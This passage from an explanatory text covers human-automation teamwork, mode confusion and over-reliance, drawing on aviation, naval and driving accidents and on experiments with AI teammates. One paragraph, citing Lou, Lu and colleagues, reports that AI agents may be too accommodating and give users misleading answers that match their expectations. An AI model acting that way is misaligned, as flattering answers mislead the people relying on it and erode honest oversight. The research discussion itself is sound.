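Some of these conflict with each other. A controller that adapts to Ruth's habits may predict her better, but it becomes harder for her to predict, and she may stop adjusting to it. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms and are slower to trust complex ones. Human partners overcome this problem through long experience of working together, and organisations with high staff turnover do so with set procedures. An adaptive machine may change too often for either to work. Similarly, an AI's accuracy can improve while its users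 still rely on what they learned about the old version.

It is also hard to design a machine that signals trouble at the right time. When ice forms on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. A human co-pilot straining at the controls would probably say something. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues argue that these thresholds tend to be either too low, which causes constant interruptions, or too high, which leaves the crew little time to respond.

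In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that no automation then in sight could fully enter into a Basic Compact, though some might one day take part in a limited way, as a young child or a novice can. AI systems have since gained several of the abilities on the list. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe agents that can plan, explain themselves and sustain long interactions, which should help them reveal intentions and interpret signals. But they note that an AI can't bear full responsibility for its actions, and that it may be too accommodating, giving users misleading answers that match their expectations. An assistant that agreed with Ruth about the alarm would recreate the problem she had with Colin.

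### Experiments with AI teammates

*Let's Think Together!* reports an experiment with NeoCITIES, a simulation in which teams allocate scarce emergency services within a time limit. Some of the three-member teams were entirely human, and others included one or two AI teammates. In both kinds of team, shared understanding developed step by step, and communication sped it up. The mixed teams benefited particularly from messages about actions and from stating their shared goals explicitly. However, people trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team shared less understanding. The measured similarity of team models was inconsistent in the mixed teams. Similarity is also hard to interpret in teams with two AI members, because they include only one person.

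Walsh and Feigh tested the two directions separately. Participants made decisions with the help of an AI. The researchers varied what each participant learned about the task and the AI, and used a quiz to check that the instructions had worked. They also used two versions of the AI. One version tried to maximise the team's score, and the researchers counted it as having a model of the user. The other tried to maximise only its own score.

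In these preliminary results, people who had learned about the AI but had incomplete knowledge of the task scored 12.8 per cent lower than people who had learned about both. People with incomplete knowledge of both scored 22.2 per cent lower. The gap of about nine points shows roughly how much knowing about the AI helped. The AI's model of the user improved the score by 5.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant, but without it people took about eight seconds longer and made about five more clicks to look up information.

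People who understood an AI that had no model of them could make up for its shortcomings, but only with considerably more time and effort. When the AI had a model of the user but the user had none of the AI, people put in less effort and did worse than when each had a model of the other. The person's model therefore mattered more for the quality of the decisions, and the machine's mattered more for the effort needed to reach them. Walsh (2023) likewise concludes in her dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, that one-way models had both good and bad effects on the team, while two-way models improved its performance.

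The experiment is weaker evidence for two-way prediction than its terminology suggests. The two versions of the AI differed in whose score they tried to maximise, so the time and effort saved may have come from the AI pursuing the same goal as the user. A program can take account of a person's goals without predicting the person's actions.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. It found that researchers had concentrated on assigning roles, coordinating work and developing shared mental models, and had paid much less attention to how teams form and how they improve over the long term. This gap is serious if Klein and colleagues are right that partners become predictable through extended experience, because a first session with an unfamiliar AI may be a poor guide to how people work with it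 after many sessions.

### Is a machine a teammate?

One objection is that a machine has no mental model to share, because a mental model has to explain events as well as predict them. The tank controller may store the fact that Ruth opens the drain when the level is high, but it has no explanation for why she does. On this view, "shared mental model" is a metaphor when one party is a machine, and it encourages people to credit the machine with understanding it lacks.

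The usual reply is that only the predictions matter. Ruth and the controller can coordinate if each correctly predicts what the other will do, regardless of what goes on inside the controller. Research on human teams partly supports this reply, because the researchers never observed anyone's understanding either. They scored ratings and card sorts, and a program that produced the same responses would have received the same score. This also means that those scores establish little about understanding.

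Ben Shneiderman, who coined the term direct manipulation, raises a separate objection to the word "teammate". He argues that it promises more than a machine can deliver, which misleads designers and disappoints users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people stay in control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI by a National Academies committee of experts, disagrees. The committee points out that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that rescue teams treat dogs and drones as contributors without expecting them to search as a person would. It still counts a soldier's helmet or map as only a tool, because neither has a role of its own that depends on what others do. The committee accepts that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but thinks the comparison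 gives designers a useful goal.

The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. The committee says that calling an AI a teammate does not give it equal authority, and notes general agreement that a person should be in charge. Its conditions for a human-AI team to outperform its members all concern the people, who must be able to predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time.

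Teamwork requires more than two-way prediction. Chess opponents try to predict each other's moves, and the better they predict, the more trouble they cause each other. Teammates also need compatible goals and a way to notice and repair wrong predictions. Designers can build some of this into a machine by giving it the team's objective or making it announce when it is near its limits. But the commitment behind the Basic Compact then comes from the designers and the organisation that runs the machine, who must answer for the machine's failures.

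### What each view implies for design

Suppose the tank controller's records show Ruth reducing the flow every night at ten. A designer who sees the controller as a tool would probably leave the job to her or give her a timer to set. The controller then behaves the same way every night, and Ruth only has to learn its rules once. The designer can focus on making those rules visible.

A designer who regards the controller as a teammate might have it reduce the flow for Ruth. That saves her some work, but the controller must then show her what it is about to do and let her stop it. She also needs to know what it will do on a night when she has a reason to leave the flow high. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues propose *coactive design* in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. This approach starts from such points of interdependence between person and machine. For the tank, the designer would work out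 where Ruth and the controller depend on each other before deciding how much the controller should do alone.

The two designs also need different tests. For the tool, the designer need only stop the task at intervals, ask Ruth what the controller will do next, and compare her answer with what it then does. For the teammate, the designer must also compare the controller's predictions of Ruth's behaviour with what she does, and repeat both tests whenever the controller adapts.

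## Why do operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

Ruth can check how well she understands the tank controller by predicting what it will do next, but airline pilots often can't predict what the computers flying their aircraft will do. Earl Wiener surveyed pilots of early automated airliners and summed up his results in the three questions he thought they asked most: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) add the question of how the pilot ever got into that mode.

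Wiener's questions roughly match the three parts of *situation awareness* listed by the National Academies committee: perceiving what is there, comprehending it and projecting what it will do soon. An operator who gets any of the answers wrong may experience an *automation surprise*. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Woods and Sarter, 1997) uses this term for cases where the automation takes an unexpected action or fails to behave as the pilot anticipated. A common cause is *mode confusion*, when an operator believes a system is in one mode but it is in another.

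Most of the research concerns the *flight management system*, a computer that can fly an airliner from just after take-off until landing. Pilots can enter a whole route, including altitudes and speeds, using a keyboard and a small screen with many pages. For quick changes they use a separate panel of knobs and buttons. The system has at least five modes for changing altitude, each with its own rules. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

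### How the confusion builds up

Mode confusion starts with an input that has more than one meaning. On one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots use the same small display to set either a rate or an angle of descent. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same on that display, but at 140 knots, the 2.5-degree angle brings the aircraft down at only about 600 feet a minute.

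A pilot who remembers the last mode they chose may still be wrong about the current one, because the system also changes modes by itself. Suppose a Boeing 737-300 pilot sets a rate of climb that is too high for the engines to sustain. As the airspeed falls out of its safe range, the system drops the chosen rate and switches to a mode that protects the airspeed. This is a sensible precaution, but the rate of climb may change sharply without any action by the pilot.

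Sometimes a pilot's own input triggers a mode they didn't ask for. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Its "open descent" mode sets the engines to idle, holds the speed by lowering the nose and ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot can select this mode deliberately, but choosing a lower altitude also activates it if the aircraft is within 200 feet of the altitude chosen earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was that close, so he had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

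The display did show the new mode, as it usually does. But a label of a few letters is easy to miss, and its meaning may depend on settings shown elsewhere in the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research on a display that briefly draws a green box around each new mode label. Even with the box, 30 to 40 per cent of the changes went undetected.

The effects may also appear long after their cause. Several 737 pilots told Sarter and Woods that they had entered a slower speed while cruising and assumed it would apply to the rest of the flight. The system stored the descent speed on a different page, which kept the old, faster figure. When the descent began, the aircraft sped up, surprising the pilots, who had expected it to slow down.

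The oven's owner can be wrong about the mode without doing any harm until they press a key. An aircraft under automatic control keeps flying, so a pilot who is wrong about its mode can cause an accident by not intervening.

### What pilots know about their own automation

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45 per cent agreed that there were still modes and features of the flight management system they didn't understand. Among pilots for whom the 737-300 was their first highly automated aircraft, 54 per cent agreed, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown another. The pilots also described particular surprises, and 28 of their reports concerned mode changes they hadn't commanded.

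A survey with so few replies can't show how common these problems are, because pilots who had experienced them may have been more likely to answer. So Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots in the same simulated situations. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated airliners, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers included events that would expose gaps in a pilot's understanding and asked questions during quiet periods.

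Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The less usual situations went much worse.

| Situation | What the pilot had to know | Pilots who fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | Disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust | 16 of 20 |
| Accelerating for take-off | Which two main mode labels will appear | 15 of 20 |
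| Climbing too steeply at a set rate | The system will change mode by itself | 11 of 20 |
| Descending to land | The height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 of 20 |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid another aircraft | Which actions switch it off | 14 of 20 suggested at least one that would not work |

The abandoned take-off is the most worrying of these cases. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they described what they would do. Of the four who included it, one said he was only following standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. Three pilots could explain the autothrottle's behaviour in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge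 when they needed it.

The researchers also switched off the *glideslope*, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the signal fails, a pointer and two guidance bars disappear from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault.

Experience helped only partly. All six trainees failed to predict the mode change in the steep climb, but so did five of the fourteen experienced pilots. One participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flights rarely expose such gaps, because pilots can keep to a few methods they know well.

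Most of these figures count answers to questions rather than mistakes at the controls. A pilot who can't name the height at which a mode becomes available may still press the right button. Two of those who forgot the autothrottle said they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods did not time how long pilots took to notice the lost glideslope, so their study gives better evidence that pilots fail to anticipate mode changes than of how often they fail to detect them. The pilots were also volunteers flying one type of aircraft in the early 1990s.

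### Is the fault too much automation?

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation*, published by the Royal Society in 1990, that operators lose track of automated systems because the systems give poor feedback, not because designers have automated too much. He pointed out that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008) also calls automation very positive for safety, but warns that crews can lose track of the active mode.

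One of Norman's cases is a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, an autopilot quietly turned the control wheel to balance an airliner that was losing fuel from one wing. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge.

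Norman then uses a thought experiment to argue that a human pilot would probably have mentioned the problem, a point Klein and colleagues later made about ice on a wing. A captain stops flying the aircraft whether the first officer or the autopilot takes over. If the first officer would have mentioned the problem, the danger comes from the autopilot's failure to report it and not from handing over the work.

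He supports this with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply. This didn't alarm him because the captain, who also held the airline's top job and had just hired him, hardly ever replied. The case shows that silence can be dangerous even when a person is flying, but it also weakens the thought experiment, which relies on a first officer who speaks freely.

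Norman attributes the missing feedback to how engineers' tasks are defined. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft level is finished once the device does that. It can do so without showing what it is doing, and the crew don't seem to need that information until something fails. Norman accepts that good feedback is hard to design. A programmer could easily add a warning for a wheel that turns too far, but the next problem will involve a different part of the aircraft. He concludes that automation is capable enough to take over the work but not to report on it as a colleague would, and that designers should make it either simpler or more capable.

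"Poor feedback" can be too easy an explanation. In all three of Norman's cases, as he acknowledges, the information was available in the cockpit and nobody attended to it. If every missed signal counts as poor feedback, no accident could count against his view. Boeing's green box was meant to improve feedback, but pilots still missed about a third of the changes.

Feedback also can't help much when the person doesn't know what it means. In the steep climb, a pilot who sees the new label still has to know it means the aircraft has stopped holding the chosen rate. Sarter and Woods therefore suggest reducing the number and complexity of modes, as well as improving displays and training. Reducing modes is a modest version of the complaint that Norman rejected, since a system with fewer modes does fewer things.

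### Air Inter 148: angle or rate

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French commission of inquiry found that the aircraft began its descent at the right place but at about 3,300 feet a minute, when the approach required about 800. The crew didn't correct the descent, and the aircraft hit the mountain about a minute later.

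The reason for the autopilot's fast descent is less certain. On the A320, one button switched the autopilot between descending at a set angle and descending at a set rate, and both values shared the same knob and display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". An angle of 3.3 degrees would have given roughly the descent the crew needed. If they set that figure while the autopilot was still in rate mode, they would have believed they were on a normal slope while the autopilot descended four times as fast.

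The commission thought this explanation fairly probable but could not prove it. The crew may have forgotten to press the button or pressed it wrongly. Or they may have known the mode and dialled the wrong number. The commission considered a fault in the control panel very unlikely but could not entirely exclude it. Both pilots died, so investigators could not ask them what they had believed.

Whichever explanation is right, the crew also failed to notice the rapid descent, although other instruments showed it. They had changed their plan for the approach late and were busy lining up with the runway and preparing the aircraft to land. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which would have sounded an alarm as it neared the terrain.

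### Asiana 214: a throttle that stopped holding speed

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilots survived, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could compare the aircraft's recorded data with what the pilots said they had expected.

The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. The aircraft was too high. The weather was clear, but the glideslope was out of service, so he had to judge the descent himself.

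| Event | What the crew believed | What the system was doing |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects "flight level change" to descend faster | The aircraft will go down | It starts to climb, because the selected altitude is 3,000 feet, above the aircraft |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the thrust levers back to idle | The autothrottle will still look after the speed | The autothrottle changes to a mode called HOLD and stops controlling speed |
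| The aircraft passes 500 feet at the correct speed of 137 knots | The approach can continue | The engines are idling, and the aircraft is sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700 |
| At about 200 feet the crew realise that they are low and slow | They can still save the approach | The autothrottle remains in HOLD and adds no power |

The crew began to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. None of the three pilots had noticed the change to HOLD. The NTSB found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle work together in this mode. The instructor had switched off one of the two *flight directors*, which display steering guidance to the pilots, but left his own on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed, which might have prevented the crash.

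The sequence of modes is well established from recorded data. The NTSB's statement of *probable cause* is a judgement about which parts of that sequence mattered most. It cites the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors it lists include fatigue, the complexity of the automation, and the inadequate description of that automation in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training.

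### John S. McCain: steering that had moved

Mode confusion can also affect a whole team. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was entering busy waters near Singapore. The commanding officer saw that the *helmsman* was having trouble steering the ship and controlling its engines at the same time. He ordered another sailor to take over the throttles at the *lee helm*, the neighbouring station on the same console.

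| Event | What the crew believed | What the system was doing |
|---|---|---|
| The crew transfer the throttles to the lee helm | The helmsman still has the steering | Steering has moved to the lee helm too, and the rudder has returned to the centre |
| The helmsman finds that his wheel has no effect and reports a loss of steering | The steering has failed | It works, but from the other station |
| The commanding officer orders the ship to slow down | Both propeller shafts are slowing | Only the left one slows, because the two throttles are not linked on the screen |

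The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder to stay on course, so centring the rudder let the ship swing left. The faster right-hand propeller then pushed it further left, across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The crew passed control between stations as they tried to recover it, but they succeeded too late. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, and ten sailors died.

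Investigators established which station controlled the rudder and engines at each stage, and concluded that nobody meant to transfer steering control. The ship was in a backup steering mode that let the crew at one station take control without agreement from the crew at the other, which the NTSB named as a contributing factor. But it gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge.

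### Were these failures of training or discipline?

In its report on the *John S. McCain*, the US Navy was even more critical of its own crew, blaming the collision mainly on complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedures. It found that nobody on the bridge was properly trained to handle a steering problem from that console. Some of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system.

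The aircraft accidents give some support to the same view. Both Air Inter pilots had less than 200 hours each in the A320. At San Francisco, a pilot who knew nothing about HOLD could have saved the aircraft by watching the airspeed and pushing the thrust levers forward, which pilots learn early in training. On this view, modes explain how the aircraft got into trouble but not why the crews failed to correct the problem.

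Poor discipline is unlikely to explain all such lapses, because they are so common. Berman and Dismukes (2010) recorded 899 deviations from correct practice by airline crews on 60 flights, with at least one on every flight. Of these, 391 were failures of monitoring. Many of the deviations were honest errors. For example, a first officer left out a step that only a few of his airline's 737s required, perhaps because he was following the routine for the others. If crews make about fifteen deviations per flight and nearly always land safely, a lapse alone doesn't explain an accident. It also matters how much harm the system allows a lapse to do, and how soon the crew can see it.

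People who attribute the crash to training can make a similar argument about design. Crews had landed 777s for years with the same autothrottle, so its HOLD mode alone can't explain the crash either. Neither argument shows which factor would have been easier to change.

Training helps, as the gap between experienced pilots and trainees in the simulator suggests, but it has limits. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer again missed the turning control wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was a single trial, but ignorance of the problem probably doesn't explain the result. Some trained pilots with years of flying experience also failed to predict the mode change in the steep climb.

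The training account therefore fits the *John S. McCain* best, because its crew lacked instruction that the Navy could have given them. It fits Air Inter 148 less well if the most probable explanation is correct, because the pilots would have known the difference between an angle and a rate, and a decimal point was a poor reminder of which one they had set. To separate the effects of training from those of design, researchers would need similar crews to fly the same approach, first with different displays and then with the same display after different training. An accident report can't make that comparison because it describes one crew with one set of controls.

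## Why do operators rely on a failing system or miss what it can do?

The crews at San Francisco and Singapore were wrong about which mode their system was in. Operators can also be wrong about how far they can depend on a system or what it can do. A ship's officer who believes the position display is always right has no reason to check it for errors. A pilot who has never heard of a function can't recognise it when it activates.

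### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A practised operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed actions, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual. They also start with little idea of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that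 manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the plant, but an emergency doesn't allow time for that.

Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators log readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

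Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. She argues from examples and earlier studies and does not measure how much attention people lose when they supervise a reliable machine, which later experiments tried to do.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used *misuse* to mean relying too much on automation and *disuse* to mean neglecting automation that would help. Bainbridge had earlier described a case of disuse in which night-shift operators ran an automated plant by hand unless a manager was there.

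False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because people may ignore or turn off a warning that interrupts them too often. If the warning rarely sounds, they may assume they are safe whenever it is silent.

One form of misuse is *automation bias*, in which people accept an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct. Some also had a usually correct computer aid that showed when something needed attention and what to do.

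Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid missed only 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. They had learned that the gauges were reliable and that the aid could be wrong, so ignorance doesn't explain these errors. But this was a short experiment with no lives at stake, and the percentages may not apply to professionals.

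### Why long reliable service weakens monitoring

Suppose a ship's satellite receiver fails on one day in a thousand. An officer who checks it against a second instrument every hour will, on average, find that the two agree nearly 24,000 times before they differ. Each check takes effort and the officer learns nothing new from it, so people understandably stop checking.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied this effect in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. Participants with the constant system detected about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with 82 per cent for those with the changing one. Participants did much better when watching the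 gauges was their only task. Automation with constant reliability therefore seems to do most harm when operators have other work, which is the usual reason for automating a task.

Operators can miss a failure without having been careless. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that an operator is complacent only if they check less often than they should, given how likely and how serious a failure is. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures, because they can't look at everything at once. An investigator who calls a crew complacent should therefore say which checks a reasonable crew would have made.

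### Royal Majesty: 34 hours off course

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) gives a detailed example. On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. For more than 34 hours, the autopilot steered by them as if they were satellite positions.

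The receiver had changed mode without the officers realising, so this was partly mode confusion. But it could not have lasted so long if any of the following checks had worked.

| Check | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| The receiver's own warning | It chirped for one second, then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters in the chart room, away from the officers' main console |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate. Both now used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed |
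| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The officers copied them from the faulty receiver |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It gave the correct position at the grounding site, but the officers did not compare the two systems properly |
| The depth alarm | Someone had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
| The first buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer saw a target on radar where he expected the buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away |
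| The second buoy | The second officer never saw it, but told the master that he had |
| The lookouts | They reported unexpected lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing |

The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The second officer had set the radar to a range of six miles. Just before the grounding, the master switched on the other radar, set to a range of 12 miles, and saw the island less than ten miles away.

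The officers heard no alarm, and they had reason to take that as a sign that the satellite signal was good. During earlier interruptions, the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded, so they had learned to expect a warning. The company had also moved the antenna a few months earlier to reduce the interruptions, and the crew complained much less afterwards.

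The NTSB suggested that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed two independent sources of position. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before, so this can't fully explain his behaviour. He may have picked up his confidence from colleagues, who trained him on the job for three weeks without any test of what he had learned. When he failed to see the second buoy, he decided that the radar might not have detected it, because the receiver showed the ship on track.

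The officers checked too little by Moray and Inagaki's standard. Comparing the ship's position with a second source is ordinary practice near land and would have taken them a few minutes. They did plot the position every hour, as the master required, and each plot seemed to confirm that all was well.

### The 737 MAX: a function pilots had not heard of

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise more readily in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle as certification rules required, Boeing added the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

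MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It used one of the aircraft's two *angle-of-attack* sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still too high. One faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

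Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX by taking a short computer course, without a simulator session. Their experience was also misleading about the control column. On the older aircraft, pulling it back stopped the stabiliser's motor from pushing the nose down, but MCAS bypassed this safeguard because it was designed for situations in which the pilot would be pulling back.

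In its safety analysis, Boeing treated the pilots as the main protection against an MCAS fault. It assumed they would notice the unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it within about four seconds, if necessary by switching off the stabiliser's motor. It therefore classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that might cause it. A real failure would also set off other warnings, including a violent shaking of the control column and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), reported that Boeing knew of a simulator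 test in which a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, a delay Boeing had judged would be catastrophic.

On 28 October 2018, the fault occurred on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The crew switched off the stabiliser's motor and reached Jakarta without knowing what had been moving the stabiliser. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

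Boeing and the FAA then told airlines how to recognise the fault and which switches would stop it. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. The crew used the switches, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was soon going so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored electrical power to it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

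Boeing had assumed that an ordinary crew would recover from this failure, but only one of the three crews known to have met it landed safely, and even that crew took much longer than four seconds to find the right switches. People who blame the pilots point out that this crew, the first to face the failure, succeeded without knowing that MCAS existed. The NTSB also said, in its comments on Ethiopia's final report, that the investigators had paid too little attention to the performance of the crew in that accident.

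### Drivers who expected too much of their cars

A car with *partial automation* steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E and its hands-free system, BlueCruise. In both, the car hit a stationary vehicle at night at over 70 miles an hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

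The crash in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 gives the clearer evidence of over-reliance. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The road was lit and straight, so he could have seen the stopped Honda from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at his speed. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver later told the company that he had definitely been paying attention.

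The system that monitored his eyes allowed this pattern because it warned a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, so a brief glance at the road restarted the count. He also had little reason to expect a stopped car on such a quiet road. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), who showed people brief scenes of driving. When only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard, people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials.

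Above 65 miles an hour, the car's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not state this limit, though it did warn that drivers must watch the road at all times. Ford designed the system this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system without the 65-mile-an-hour cutoff, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect that system to respond reliably in such conditions.

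The NTSB concluded that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, and blamed the crash on distraction caused by relying on it too much. The evidence about his understanding is limited. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown some knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford, but he declined an interview with investigators. He may have known that he had to supervise the car without knowing that its cruise control would not respond to a stopped vehicle at his speed.

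The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about drivers' mental models because the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using her phone, and travelling about 27 miles an hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB still included over-reliance on BlueCruise in the probable cause. It also found that the eye-monitoring system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. According to Newsday, Ford says the system isn't fully autonomous and checks that drivers pay attention.

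A product's name can also lead drivers to expect too much of its automation. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's decision that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" to market its driver assistance was misleading. The decision concerned advertising and did not establish that the names had caused any particular crash.

### What training could have fixed

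Better training could have helped on the *Royal Majesty*. The company could have bought classroom and simulator courses from the autopilot's manufacturer, but it relied on officers to teach each other. A newcomer who learns this way mostly sees the equipment working. An exercise in which the satellite signal failed would have taught the second officer to look for the letters "DR" and to trust a lookout's report over the map on his screen.

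Training courses were unlikely to cover the weakness in the position alarm, because nobody had noticed that the two manufacturers had made different assumptions. The receiver marked its dead-reckoned positions as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot's maker said nobody had told it that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB therefore recommended redesigning such equipment so that receivers sound an alarm until someone silences it and autopilots compare independent sources of position.

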